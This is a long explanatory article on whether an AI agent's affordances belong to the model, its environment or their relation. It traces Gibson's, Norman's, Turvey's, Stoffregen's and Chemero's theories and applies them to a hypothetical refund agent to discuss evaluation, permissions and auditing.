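# Whether an AI Agent's Affordances Belong to the Model, the Environment or the Relation Between Them

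## Affordances and the parts of an AI agent

An affordance is a possibility for action that an environment offers an agent. For example, a staircase affords climbing to most adults, and a database affords lookups to a program that holds the password. The word comes from ecological psychology, which studies perception as something animals do while moving around in their surroundings. Designers, roboticists and people who test artificial intelligence have since borrowed it. Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about whether an affordance is a property of the environment or of the relation between the environment and the agent.

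People who evaluate AI agents have run into the same disagreement. An AI agent is, roughly, a language model connected to software that lets its output change things. When a company reports that its agent can send email or move money, the report might describe the model, the systems around the model, or the combination, and each of these can change while the others stay the same.

### Gibson's word

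In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, the American psychologist James J. Gibson defined the affordances of the environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes". Affordances can be harmful; the brink of a cliff, for example, affords falling off. Gibson made up the noun from the verb "to afford" because he knew of no existing term that referred to both the environment and the animal.

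Gibson was arguing against the view that people first see a neutral object, with a shape and a colour, and that the mind then adds a meaning to it. Gestalt psychologists had already objected that people seem to perceive the meaning as quickly as the colour. Kurt Koffka, for years Gibson's colleague at Smith College, held that a postbox has a "demand character", meaning that it invites a person to post a letter. But Koffka located that invitation in the person's experience and thought it depended on the person's needs, so a postbox invited only people who had a letter to post. Gibson accepted the observation but rejected the dependence on need. On his account, the real postbox affords posting to anyone who writes letters and lives where a postal service collects them, even when that person has nothing to send.

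An affordance therefore depends on the animal's body but not on its needs. In Gibson's example, a surface affords sitting if it is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and about as high as the sitter's knee. Even rigidity and extent, which sound like ordinary physical properties, have to be judged against the animal's weight and size. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. Knee height also varies from sitter to sitter, so a stool can be a seat for a father but not for his small daughter, and she can grow into it over a few years without the stool changing. Gibson concluded that nobody can measure an affordance the way physicists measure things, in standard units and without reference to an animal.

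Gibson wrote that an affordance "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer". In the same passage he called it neither an objective property nor a subjective one, or both, if the reader preferred. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* (Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso, 2018) traces this way of talking to the philosopher William James, whose ideas Gibson had learned as a student at Princeton. James held that there is only one kind of stuff, which can be described in physical or psychological terms. His influence helps explain why Gibson was comfortable with the remark, but it doesn't settle how to interpret it.

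The reference to the observer may only fix the unit of measurement, so that the height of the stool is a fact about the stool and the sitter's leg serves as the ruler. Gibson's description of affordances as "properties taken with reference to" the observer fits this reading. Or the leg may be part of what the affordance is, in which case the affordance belongs to stool and sitter as a pair, much as being taller than someone involves two people. Michael Turvey later turned the first reading into a theory of affordances as dispositions of the environment, which, like fragility, show themselves only in the right conditions. Thomas Stoffregen and Anthony Chemero developed the second in different ways. Malo and Prié (2024), in *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances*, report that both camps trace their view to Gibson, the relational camp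 by quoting his statement that an affordance is neither objective nor subjective. Malo and Prié see no consensus today and no solution close at hand.

### The designer's sense

Many people know the word "affordance" from design, where its meaning differs from Gibson's. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman introduced it to designers in 1988 with *The Psychology of Everyday Things*. They took it to mean an action that the user readily perceives, and said they had put an affordance on the screen when they had drawn a button. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, Norman (1999) took the blame for this usage. He wrote that he had meant perceived affordances, which are "not at all the same as real ones". A touch-sensitive screen affords touching everywhere on its surface. An icon shows the user where touching is worthwhile but doesn't add to what the user can do, and neither does a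 cursor that turns from an arrow into a hand. To change the affordance itself, the designer would have to lock the mouse button whenever the cursor had the wrong shape.

Gibson described cases in which people misperceive affordances. Infants in one experiment would not crawl onto a sturdy sheet of glass laid over a drop, although it would have held them, and adults sometimes walk into closed glass doors. In Gibson's sense, an affordance exists whether or not anyone notices it, and this is the relevant sense when someone asks what an AI agent can do.

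### The parts of an agent

The vocabulary for AI agents is new and inconsistent. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, opens with one of its writers complaining that they had heard many explanations of "harness" and "scaffold" at a machine-learning conference and could not see why the explanations disagreed. The usual definition of an agent is a model plus a harness.

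The model is the trained network. It takes in text and outputs text, keeps no memory between calls, and stops after each answer. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model. It builds the model's context (the text the model receives at each step), carries out the tool calls and ends the run. A tool is an operation that the harness lets the model call, such as a database query. A permission is an authorisation to use a tool or resource. The environment is whatever the tools act on.

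*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, divides the harness into six components: an interface for observations, a manager for the context, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for the state of the work, and a layer for checks and rules. Together they determine what the model sees and what it can do. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add two elements that the usual formula omits. They write a configured system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority. Including U is useful because someone has to grant the agent's permissions.

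### One refund, step by step

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent's model is an ordinary language model from one of the large developers. Its tools look up an order, check a customer's identity, issue a refund and send a confirmation. The agent has permission to refund up to 100 dollars, and an employee must approve anything larger. The environment includes the order database, the ticket system, the payment service and the customers.

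A customer writes that a 40-dollar kettle arrived cracked. The harness puts the message into the context, together with the shop's instructions and a description of each tool. After looking up the order and checking who the customer is, the model produces structured text that names the refund tool and supplies its arguments, an order number and the amount of 40. No money has moved yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness reads the request, checks it against the permissions and passes it to the payment service with the shop's credentials. The payment service moves the money and returns a reference number. The harness adds that result to the context and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer without a tool request, such as a note telling the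 customer that the refund is on its way.

That note is separate from the refund itself. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of a run as the final state of the environment. A booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also sketches a test for an agent much like the shop's. The graders, the pieces of logic that score a run, check for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. They also require an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation, all within ten turns.

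How well the 100-dollar limit works depends on where it is applied. In Anthropic's sketch, a grader applies it, which would mark a 150-dollar refund as a failure afterward but not prevent it. The shop could write the limit into the model's instructions, where it would hold as long as the model complied. Or the shop could build it into the code that calls the payment service, which would then block a 150-dollar request whatever the model wrote. Norman drew a similar distinction for people. A locked mouse button is a physical constraint that makes clicking impossible, whereas a convention about cursor shapes only discourages it.

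His distinction between real and perceived affordances also applies to agents. The model receives a description of the refund tool but not its code. If the shop's credentials have expired, refunds still appear in the description, but every call fails. If the lookup tool runs on a database account with write access, the agent may be able to alter orders, although no description mentions it. An evaluator who reads only the list of tools will miss both the broken refunds and the undocumented write access.

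### What has acquired the new property?

Suppose the shop had started more cautiously. For the first month, the agent could only look up orders and draft replies, and an employee issued the refunds. Then the shop connected the refund tool to the harness and supplied the credentials. The model's weights did not change. Neither did the code of the payment service, which has accepted refund orders from authorised callers for years. Yet when the next customer reports a cracked kettle, the agent refunds 40 dollars without an employee's involvement. What now has a property that it lacked a month ago?

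One answer is that the property belongs to the model, which can now issue refunds, or can now exercise an ability it already had. Another is that it belongs to the environment, because a new action is available in the back office; Turvey's account leans toward this answer. A third is that it belongs to the agent and the back office together, either as a relation between them or as a feature of the whole system, which is roughly Chemero's and Stoffregen's view.

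The harness visibly changed, but whether that counts as a change to the agent or to its environment depends on which of them the harness belongs to. Gibson faced a similar problem with hand tools, and treated a stick in use as an extension of the arm. The harness is also hard to separate from the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) excludes the model's weights and the target environment from its definition of a harness, but notes that the boundary is not always sharp, because developers do some of a model's later training with a particular harness. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, and reports that the model calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

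What an evaluator has to test depends on where the affordance belongs. If a shop agent's power to issue refunds belongs to the model, testing the model should be enough, and the result should carry over to other shops that use the same model. If it belongs to the environment, the evaluator can audit the shop's tools and credentials without testing the model, but learns nothing about any other shop. If it belongs to the combination, the evaluator has to test the two together, and test them again when either changes. Benchmark scores cannot establish which of these is right. *When Agents Fail* (2026) points out that performance on an agent benchmark reflects the joint behaviour of model and harness, and that a single score does not show how much each contributed.

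Some evaluators place affordances in the environment, at least in their vocabulary. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, defines affordances as "the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that a system has available, such as internet access. Apollo distinguishes these from a system's "absolute capabilities", the full set of behaviours it could exhibit, and holds that affordances determine which of those capabilities the system can exercise at present. It recommends auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances, so the shop's decision to hand over the credentials would call for an audit even though the model is unchanged.

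The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that the makers of the most advanced models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists the ability to use tools under "model capabilities", and puts access to tools and the level of human oversight under a separate heading for "model affordances" and other sources of risk. The refund agent's skill in calling the tool would fall under the first heading, and the tool itself and the missing employee under the second. This division is workable and close to Apollo's. But the chapter's glossary treats versions of a model "with access to different tools" as different versions of the model, so the shop's new tool would count as a change to the model. The Commission was concerned with larger matters, including critical infrastructure, and there the classification affects what a provider has to test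 again, because the code lets providers tie extra evaluations to training compute, for example, or to affordances.

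## Treating affordances as dispositions of the environment

Turvey and his colleagues held that affordances are dispositions of things in the environment, so an empty staircase is climbable in much the way that salt is soluble while still in the packet. The *Affordances* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as the standard view since 1981 and the basis of most experiments on the subject.

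### Affordances and effectivities

The view grew out of a dispute about perception. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that animals detect shapes, colours and textures and then infer what they can do from these properties. Turvey, Shaw, Reed and Mace (1981), in *Ecological laws of perceiving and acting*, replied that animals can detect affordances directly, because natural laws connect affordances to the light that reaches the eye. To make that case, they needed a more precise definition of affordances than Gibson's.

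They proposed that a thing X affords an activity Y for a thing Z if and only if certain properties of X and Z complement each other. A crevice affords crawling into for a lizard when the crevice's width suits the lizard's. They called the animal's side of the match an effectivity. For example, a climbable thing pairs with a climber. The word "shoe" does not name an affordance under this scheme, because one shoe offers many activities.

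In 1992, Turvey gave a stricter version. As Ferretti and Zipoli Caiani (2024), in *An all-purpose framework for affordances*, restate it, the definition concerns a system that consists of an object and an organism joined together. One can write the system as W = j(X_p, Z_q), where:

- X is a thing in the environment, and p is a property of X.
- Z is an animal, and q is a property of Z.
- j stands for joining the two, and W is the system that results.

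Then p is an affordance of X, and q is the matching effectivity of Z, if and only if there is a third property r, the action itself, such that:

1. W has r.
2. W has neither p nor q.
3. Neither X nor Z has r alone.

Let X be a staircase and Z an adult. The property p is the staircase's climbability, which depends on the height, depth and firmness of its steps. The property q is the adult's ability to climb such steps, which depends on the adult's legs, strength and balance. The property r is climbing. When the adult goes up the stairs, climbing takes place in the system of adult and staircase, as condition 1 requires. Condition 3 also holds, because stair climbing requires both the staircase and the adult.

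Condition 2 is harder to follow. Turvey explained it with salt, whose solubility comes from the electrical attraction between its ions. Once the salt has dissolved, that attraction no longer exists. *Affordances, Part 1* (2010), a psychology blog post that defends Turvey's view, admits that it is unclear how this applies to action, because a person who sits down on a chair keeps the same dimensions. A staircase likewise stays climbable while someone is on it. The condition makes more sense as a claim about which thing has which property. In their 1981 paper, Turvey and colleagues treated dissolving as a property of the salt and water together, and solubility as a property of the salt alone. Similarly, the staircase is climbable and the adult is able to climb, but the two together are neither climbable nor able to climb.

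The formal conditions don't depend on Z being alive, so the shop's refund agent can take the animal's place, although Turvey and his colleagues were writing about animals and held that affordances "exist only in their mutuality with living things". Here Z is the model and X is the back office, including the refund tool, the credentials and the payment service. (This puts the harness on the environment's side, which the definition does not require.) The property p is that the back office will turn a well-formed request for up to 100 dollars into a refund. The property q is that the model produces such a request, with the right order number and amount, when a ticket calls for one. The action r is refunding 40 dollars for the cracked kettle. The model only outputs text and the payment service never starts a refund by itself, so neither has r alone.

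On this account, the shop changed X when it connected the refund tool after a month. The model could already write well-formed requests, and the back office acquired the property that complements them. Turvey and colleagues noted that dispositions come in orders. A magnet is disposed to attract iron filings, and a magnetizable piece of metal is disposed to acquire that disposition. Even in the first month, the back office was like the magnetizable metal, since connecting one tool would make it afford refunds. An evaluator who expects an agent's tools to change has a reason to record what the environment could easily come to afford as well as what it affords today.

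Although the definition assigns the affordance to the environment, the two sides are symmetrical. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water and water has a disposition to dissolve salt, and which one counts as the disposition and which as its complement depends on the speaker's interest. An inspection of the back office therefore examines p but not q, so a shop could pass it with a model that mixes up order numbers.

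### Reasons to put affordances in the environment

A disposition exists before anything brings it out. Salt is soluble before anybody drops it in water, and a staircase is climbable when the building is empty. Turvey relied on this to explain how animals control their actions in advance, since an animal preparing to leap over a ditch has to respond to something that exists before the leap. This also matters to anyone assessing an AI agent, because a lookup tool with unnoticed write access makes the shop's orders alterable from its first day, even if the logs record no altered orders for years.

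A researcher can therefore study the environment's side of the match before the agent arrives. Turvey and colleagues used the example of the marsh periwinkle, a snail that climbs plant stems. Following the philosopher Rom Harré, they took "climbable" to mean that a stem will support climbing because of properties it always has. These include its rigidity, height, surface area and texture, which a botanist could measure without a snail present. The matching properties of the snail are its mass, the viscosity of its mucus and the flexibility of its underside. An auditor can likewise study the AI agent's environment by reading the refund tool's code, trying its credentials and checking where the 100-dollar limit applies.

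Even if affordances exist only alongside living things, it might be possible to study one before a particular agent exists. In *Perceiving Potentiality*, the philosopher Barbara Vetter reads Turvey as requiring only that some animal has the matching effectivity. On that reading, a stem is climbable before a particular snail hatches, provided that there are snails. The psychologist Claire Michaels went further, giving a qualified defence of "generic" affordances, which exist even when nothing can yet use them. She argued that such affordances could put selection pressure on a species, much as an unexploited berry might give an advantage to animals that evolve the ability to digest it. An obscure flaw in a payment service would be a generic affordance if no current model could exploit it but a later one could.

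An auditor's findings about one environment may not apply to another. Vetter points out that many different underlying properties can support the same affordance. People perceive milk as nourishing without perceiving the lactose that helps make it so, and other foods nourish them in other ways. Two shops can both make refunds possible through entirely different payment software, so an audit of one provides little evidence about the other.

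Putting affordances in the environment also helps to explain how animals could perceive them, which was the issue in dispute with Fodor and Pylyshyn. Turvey and colleagues proposed a chain of two laws: a pattern in the light guarantees that the stem has some ordinary property, and that property guarantees that the stem is climbable. They guessed that the property might be having an upright opaque surface of some minimum height that takes up a certain range of the snail's field of view. If both laws hold, a snail that responds to the pattern will be right about the stem without inferring anything.

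The refund agent has no such law to rely on, only a written description of its tools that may be out of date. This part of the case for dispositions therefore doesn't apply to AI agents, although an evaluator can inspect the affordance even if the agent lacks reliable information about it.

### The objection that dispositions never fail

Turvey held that dispositions "never fail to be actualized when conjoined with suitable circumstances". Salt always dissolves in enough fresh water, but a healthy adult can stand at the foot of a firm staircase without climbing it. In *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System*, Stoffregen (2003) called the reliance on dispositions in Turvey's definition problematic. In a passage that Vetter quotes, he wrote that affordances are "what one can do, not what one must do". Chemero, who treats affordances as relations, makes a similar complaint.

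The objection covers agents that decline to act and agents that try and fail. A defender of Turvey can answer the first case by counting the agent's intention among the suitable circumstances. The staircase is then climbable because the adult would climb it if they tried. Vetter finds even this version too strong, because an agent can try and still fail. An object of the right size affords grasping to an infant, yet most of the infant's attempts fail. A defender could restrict the claim to competent graspers, but that would leave unexplained what the object affords this infant.

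Another defence is to blame every failure on the circumstances. *Affordances, Part 1* draws on Turvey to conclude that researchers whose data show no lawful relationship have not yet run the right experiment and should keep going. That is often good advice. If a refund agent fails on seven tickets out of a hundred, someone should check whether those seven arrived while the credentials had lapsed. But software that runs a language model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same ticket can lead to a correct refund in one run and a wrong amount in the next. If a tester calls the circumstances of the second run unsuitable merely because it failed, no result could count against the claim that the agent can issue refunds.

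Ferretti and Zipoli Caiani apply the strict version more narrowly. They argue that seeing a graspable object automatically activates motor areas of the brain, whether or not the person moves, and that some patients with brain damage cannot stop themselves from handling objects within reach. For the ordinary actions of healthy people, they prefer a probabilistic account, because grasping a mug's handle depends on the person's intention.

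### Replies that give up the guarantee

The probabilistic account comes from the philosopher Andrea Scarantino, who argued in 2003 that affordances are dispositions whose manifestation need not be certain. As Vetter presents the analysis, an object X affords something to an organism O at a time t when a nested conditional is true. If background conditions C (the normal state of the surroundings) held, then, if triggering circumstances T occurred, a manifestation M involving X and O would follow with probability p. M may be something the organism does, such as climbing, or something that happens to it, such as falling off a cliff.

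The formula suits the refund agent. C could be that the payment service is running, the credentials are valid and the order database is up to date. T is the arrival of a ticket that deserves a refund, M is the correct refund, and p is the probability that M follows. Botched refunds lower p, but refunds the agent never attempts because no ticket called for them do not, since T never occurred. A claim that an agent issues refunds correctly 95 percent of the time means little until someone specifies C and T.

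Low values of p are a problem for this account. Ferretti and Zipoli Caiani require only a probability greater than zero, so a locked user account affords entry to anyone who might guess the password. Scarantino was inclined to reserve the word "affordance" for reliable cases, which is closer to what most people mean by it but leaves open how reliable a case must be.

Vetter drops the conditional and treats a disposition as a potentiality, a property that consists in something's being possible for the object, more or less easily. She argues that words such as "breakable" express possibility, and that nobody can name the stimulus that would set off a talkative person's talkativeness. Fragility also comes in degrees, whereas a conditional is either true or false. A champagne glass and a rock both have the potentiality to break, but the rock has too little of it to be called fragile, and how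 much is enough depends on the context. Vetter counts affordances as potentialities too, so an object can be graspable by an infant to only a low degree.

This answers both halves of the objection, because a possibility can go unrealised for any reason, including incompetence. But potentialities predict less. Scarantino's formula gives a number for stated conditions, while Vetter's degrees concern how easily something could happen, and a completion rate is only one kind of evidence about that. An agent might issue no improper refunds in a thousand ordinary tickets and still issue one readily when a customer words the request in a certain way. Scarantino's version is more useful for evaluating a routine service, but on Vetter's, a rate of zero in testing doesn't show that a rare and harmful action is impossible, or even difficult.

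Heras-Escribano (2019), in *The Ontology of Affordances*, also characterises affordances as dispositional properties. Sepúlveda–Pedro (2021), in *In the Pursuit of an Ecological and Enactive Theory of Affordances*, explains how Heras-Escribano avoids two older positions. According to the "Aristotelian" one, a disposition is not real until the conditions for showing it occur, which implies that gold wasn't malleable before people learned to work it. According to the "Platonic" one, dispositions are real even if those conditions never occur, which commits its supporters to things that exist only in the abstract. Heras-Escribano instead adopts Gilbert Ryle's idea that a statement about a disposition is an "inference-ticket". Calling a glass fragile entitles others to expect it to break when struck, without reporting a further fact about the glass.

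We can be entitled to expect something that then doesn't happen, so on this reading dispositions no longer seem to need the guarantee. But this position claims less than the original one, since Turvey and colleagues insisted that possibilities for action really exist in an animal's surroundings.

An earlier paper, *Are affordances normative?* (Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo, 2016), argues that affordances have no built-in standard of correctness, and that people bring the standard with them when they judge an action by social rules. It was a response to Chemero, who had treated affordances as normative, so that using one could go right or wrong. Suppose the agent refunds 90 dollars for the 40-dollar kettle. The back office afforded that refund just as it afforded the correct one, and the larger refund is a mistake because of the shop's policy. Testers who want a completion rate therefore have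 to state what counts as completion, because they can't find that out by inspecting the tools.

Sepúlveda–Pedro, who argues that only living things give their surroundings meaning, objects that a dispositional account of this kind would fit a well-designed robot as well as an organism. This is hardly a defect for an evaluator of AI agents, who wants to find out what the system can bring about. Sepúlveda–Pedro also objects that if evolution fixes affordances in advance, the account has trouble with organisms that improvise and develop new skills. This objection is more awkward for the evaluator, because AI agents can also find uses for a tool that its designers never listed, and an auditor who catalogues the tool's dispositions beforehand may miss those uses.

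### Masks, keys and revoked permissions

A glass packed in bubble wrap would survive a knock, but it is still fragile. Its fragility depends on what it is made of, which the packing hasn't changed. Philosophers say the packing masks the disposition, meaning it blocks the disposition without removing it.

Other dispositions, which philosophers call extrinsic, depend on something outside the object. Vetter uses the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick's example of a key with the power to open a particular door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses that power, although the key itself hasn't changed. It keeps its intrinsic potentiality to open locks of the old shape, which it would have even if no such lock existed. But its power to open this door depended on a potentiality that the key and door had jointly, and they lost it when the lock was changed.

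Suppose the shop revokes the refund agent's permission after some complaints. Whether this masks the affordance or removes it depends on how the shop does it. If the shop only adds a line to the model's instructions forbidding refunds, the credentials still work, and the payment service will still carry out any request the model makes. The instruction doesn't even mask the affordance, because it only makes a request less likely. A mask would stop the request from taking effect, as bubble wrap stops a blow from breaking a glass.

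If the shop adds a filter to the harness that discards every refund request but leaves the credentials in place, the filter works like bubble wrap. If the payment service cancels the credentials, the case is like the changed lock. The model can still write a well-formed request, and the payment service still accepts requests from other callers, but this agent has lost its power to issue refunds at this shop even though its weights have not changed.

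An auditor learns more by asking what remains in place during the block than by asking whether the shop can undo the change. The shop can undo either change, by switching off the filter or by obtaining new credentials, just as the locksmith can refit the old lock. But the filter leaves the credentials live, and a bug or a second tool might give the agent a way to use them. Once the payment service has cancelled the credentials, a bug in the filter no longer creates that risk. A risk assessment should therefore list a masked affordance along with whatever is masking it.

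Even so, people could disagree about whether the shop removed the affordance or only masked it by adding the filter. It removed the affordance if the harness counts as part of the back office, but only masked it if the harness is more like packing around a glass. The theory of dispositions has no rule for deciding where an object ends and its surroundings begin.

On Vetter's account, if a key and a door jointly have the potentiality for one to open the other, it follows that the key has the power to open that door and the door has the potentiality to be opened by that key. Vetter concludes that Turvey and his relational critics have been describing different parts of one package, and that which part to call the "affordance" is a merely verbal question. An evaluator still has to keep the parts separate, because cancelling a credential destroys some of them and leaves others intact. After the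 cancellation, "this model can issue refunds" is true if it means that the model could do so with a working refund tool, but false if it means that the model could do so at this shop today.

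## Treating affordances as relations or as properties of the whole system

Whether an agent can issue refunds at a particular shop depends on both the model and the back office. Turvey's scheme covers both, but he used "affordance" only for the environment's part. Stoffregen and Chemero instead define an affordance in terms of both. For Stoffregen, it is a property of the animal and its environment taken as one system, while for Chemero it is a relation between the two.

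### Stoffregen's emergent properties

*To afford or not to afford* (Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues, 2007), a paper by roboticists that compares the rival definitions, explains Stoffregen's main worry, which was about perception. If affordances belong to the environment alone, and affordances are what animals perceive, then an animal perceives facts only about its environment. An adult who saw that a staircase was climbable would still have to work out whether they could climb it, an extra step that Gibson's theory of direct perception rules out.

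In *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System*, Stoffregen therefore rewrote Turvey's definition and kept most of the symbols. Let W = (X_p, Z_q) be a system made up of a thing X with a property p and an animal Z with a property q. The relation between the two properties, which Stoffregen writes as p/q, defines a higher-order property h. Then h is an affordance of W if and only if:

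1. W has h.
2. Neither X nor Z has h.

Stoffregen's affordance, h, belongs to the staircase and the adult together, rather than to the staircase, as Turvey's p did. Stoffregen also dropped the puzzling condition that the combined system has neither p nor q. Turvey's third property, r, was the climbing itself, whereas h can be present when nobody is climbing. According to Borowiecki (2025), in *Neural Mechanisms of Organism-Dependent Affordances*, Stoffregen holds that behaviour happens when an affordance coincides with an intention or goal. An adult who stays at the foot of the stairs is therefore no problem for his account, because the system has h but the adult doesn't want to go up.

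The notation p/q looks like division, and the early experiments did use division. In 1984, William Warren found that people judge whether they can climb a step by the ratio of its height to their own leg length. A step stops being climbable at one value of this ratio, which he called the critical point, and takes the least energy to climb at another, the optimal point. The ratio is a property of neither the step nor the leg, so it is a good model for h. Şahin and colleagues still consider division a crude simplification, although it was good enough for the actions these experiments covered.

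For the refund agent, p and q can stay the same as in Turvey's version, and h is the possibility that this model issues a correct refund at this shop.

However, the definition is too broad. Borowiecki quotes Kirlik's 2004 complaint that it "lacks any substantive linkage to the 'opportunity for action' notion". The combined weight of an adult and a staircase also belongs to the pair and to neither member, but it isn't something the adult can do. The monthly cost of running the model and the back office together would also meet the definition. An evaluator who adopts Stoffregen's definition has to add that h concerns an action and specify which one.

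A more recent article, *Higher order affordances*, proposes that many affordances, perhaps most, emerge from non-additive relations among other affordances. For example, the shop's agent has one tool for reading customer records and another for sending email. With both, it can send one customer's address to another customer, which neither tool would allow alone. An evaluator who examines the tools one at a time would miss this.

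### Chemero's relations

Chemero agreed that an affordance involves both sides but saw no need to give the pair a property of its own. If Anna is taller than Ben, there is a relation between Anna and Ben, and nobody has to add that the two of them form a system with a special feature. In 2003 he defined affordances as relations between the abilities of organisms and features of the environment, and wrote them in the form

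Affords-φ(feature, ability)

where φ is the behaviour in question. A staircase gives us Affords-climbing(steps of this height and firmness, the ability to climb such steps). The shop gives us Affords-refunding(a back office that pays out on valid requests, the ability to write valid requests). Because every affordance now comes labelled with a behaviour, the weight of the adult and the staircase no longer qualifies. (Şahin and colleagues went on to add the effect of the behaviour as a further term.)

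Chemero uses "feature" to mean something about a situation, not just about one object in it. *Exploring the Multi-Layered Affordances of Composing and Performing Interactive Music* reports his view that an entire situation can support an action or even call for it. A chair floating upside down in a swimming pool still has its seat and legs, but nobody can sit on it. Similarly, the refund tool can't issue refunds while the payment service is down, even if its code has no faults.

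The other term, ability, replaces Turvey's effectivity. Chemero made the change because dispositions never fail. Salt that stays solid in water already full of salt hasn't failed, because the conditions for dissolving weren't met. Abilities can fail, on his view, because they are functional properties, which an organism has as a result of its evolution or individual development. A function sets a standard that performance can fall short of. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it pumps badly, and a good climber who slips still has the ability to climb. If the refund agent mishandles seven tickets in a hundred while every system is working, Chemero can say that it has the ability and that the ability failed seven times.

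The psychologist Andrew Wilson, who defends Turvey's dispositional view, thinks it can explain failure too. In his blog post *You Cannot Perceive a Relational Affordance (A Purple Peril)* (2018), he points out that an effectivity is complicated and the body has to learn to assemble it. When a climber slips, the right effectivity may not have been in place. This is a fair reply for bodies, but it has the same problem as blaming the circumstances if the slip is the only evidence that something was missing.

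Chemero's version also has weaknesses for anyone measuring an AI agent. Its formula includes no number, so it doesn't settle how many times an agent can fail and still have an ability. The appeal to history is awkward too, because it might exclude abilities that an evaluator would certainly want to count. Training a model to call tools is at least a rough counterpart of development, but a model might also be good at exploiting a flaw in the payment software without being trained for it. If an ability requires the right kind of history, this skill might not qualify.

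In his 2009 book *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science*, Chemero added time to the account and called the result "Affordances 2.0". In this version, an animal alters its surroundings by using what they afford, and the altered surroundings influence which abilities it develops next. *The Case for Design Affordances* (Koutamanis, 2025) gives an everyday example of each effect. A walker who keeps having to push a branch aside may eventually cut it off, changing the path, and people with mobile phones learned to type with their thumbs. *Enacting a social ecology* presents Chemero's dynamic account as a reconciliation with enactivism, a school of cognitive science whose founders had complained that Gibson's affordances seemed fixed and waiting to be discovered.

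AI agents could go through a similar cycle. Developers train a model on runs that use certain standard tools, other companies then prefer those tools because the model handles them well, and the logs of that use could be used to train the next model.

### Abilities within a shared practice

Chemero's relation raises the question of whose abilities count. In *A Rich Landscape of Affordances* (2014), Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein look beyond the individual and define affordances as relations between aspects of the material environment and the "abilities available in a form of life". "Form of life" is Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase, and refers to the regular ways of behaving, including customs and conventions, that a kind of animal or a community shares. *Cultural Affordances*, which builds on their definition, uses the example of chimpanzees that crack nuts with rocks. Only some chimpanzees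 do this, and rocks and nuts afford cracking only to those with the necessary body and skill.

Rietveld and Kiverstein's view implies that the affordances available in a practice barely change when an individual is born or dies, but do change when the practice itself changes or dies out, as they explained in the comments under another of Wilson's posts, *Relational Theories of Affordances are Functional, Not Mechanistic (A Purple Peril)* (2016). Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2018), in *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for ‘higher’ cognition*, reconcile this view with Chemero's by using two levels. They refer to the abilities in the whole form of life to describe what a niche offers, and to an individual's ability to explain what that individual does.

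They also separate affordances from solicitations, which are the affordances that stand out to someone as relevant at the moment. An academic writing at her desk could water the plants, rearrange the books or go home early, but if things are going well, she is drawn only to the keyboard, the screen, the coffee and a small pile of papers. Most of what she could do in the office would be inappropriate, weird or forbidden. So on this account, a rule against an action leaves the affordance in place and changes which actions are appropriate.

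This doesn't fit AI agents exactly, because they don't live in communities the way people do. The closest thing to a practice is probably the handling of refunds in online shops, by employees and by many different agents. On that reading, a shop's back office affords refunds because competent participants can issue them there, whichever model the shop itself uses. At the two levels, an evaluator can then usefully ask what a competent agent could do with these tools and what the present agent can do with them. A shop that expects to change models every few months needs both answers.

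### Whether anyone can perceive a relation

Wilson's main objection to all of these accounts starts from Gibson's remark that the central question for the theory is not whether affordances exist but "whether information is available in ambient light for perceiving them". The pattern of light that reaches an eye depends on which surfaces the light has reflected off. A coffee mug and a hand both have surfaces, but the relation between them doesn't. Wilson concludes that the relation can't leave any pattern in the light, so nobody can perceive it, and it is therefore useless for explaining behaviour.

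In *Affordances are Not Relations, Part 1* (2016), Wilson makes the same argument about touch. Someone who hefts an object feels how strongly it resists movement in each of the three dimensions, which the inertia tensor describes mathematically. The tensor is a property of the object. A person's strength picks out the subset of tensors belonging to objects that person can move, but it doesn't produce the information they get by touch. If the relation between person and object did produce that information, Wilson argues, somebody would have to explain why it produced one set of moveable objects for him and a different set for another person.

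He also raises the problem of how learning would work. If an affordance exists only in relation to an ability I already have, I can't perceive it before I have the ability, and it can't guide me while I acquire that ability. It is also unclear how a person who can't reach a high shelf would know to fetch someone taller. An affordance that belongs to the environment can stay the same while the learner learns to detect it.

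Bruineberg and colleagues describe a case that counts against the main objection. On open ground, the horizon cuts across objects at the height of the observer's eyes, so a branch that appears above the horizon is higher than the observer's eyes and one that appears below it is lower. The light therefore carries information about the height of the branch relative to the observer, and so about whether the observer can pass under it. The relation has no surface of its own, but it still affects the pattern of light reaching the eye, because that pattern depends partly on where the eye is. Similarly, Warren and a colleague found in experiments that people judge whether they can walk through a gap on a scale set by their own perceived eye height. This reply works well for affordances that depend on body size but less well for those that depend on strength or skill, since the horizon carries no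 information about whether anybody can lift the branch.

A reader of Wilson's 2016 post replied in more general terms, arguing that moving a rod creates information about both the rod and the person moving it, so the mover could in principle perceive a relation between them. Wilson answered that to be perceived, a thing must not only be real but also interact with light or some other energy to create information.

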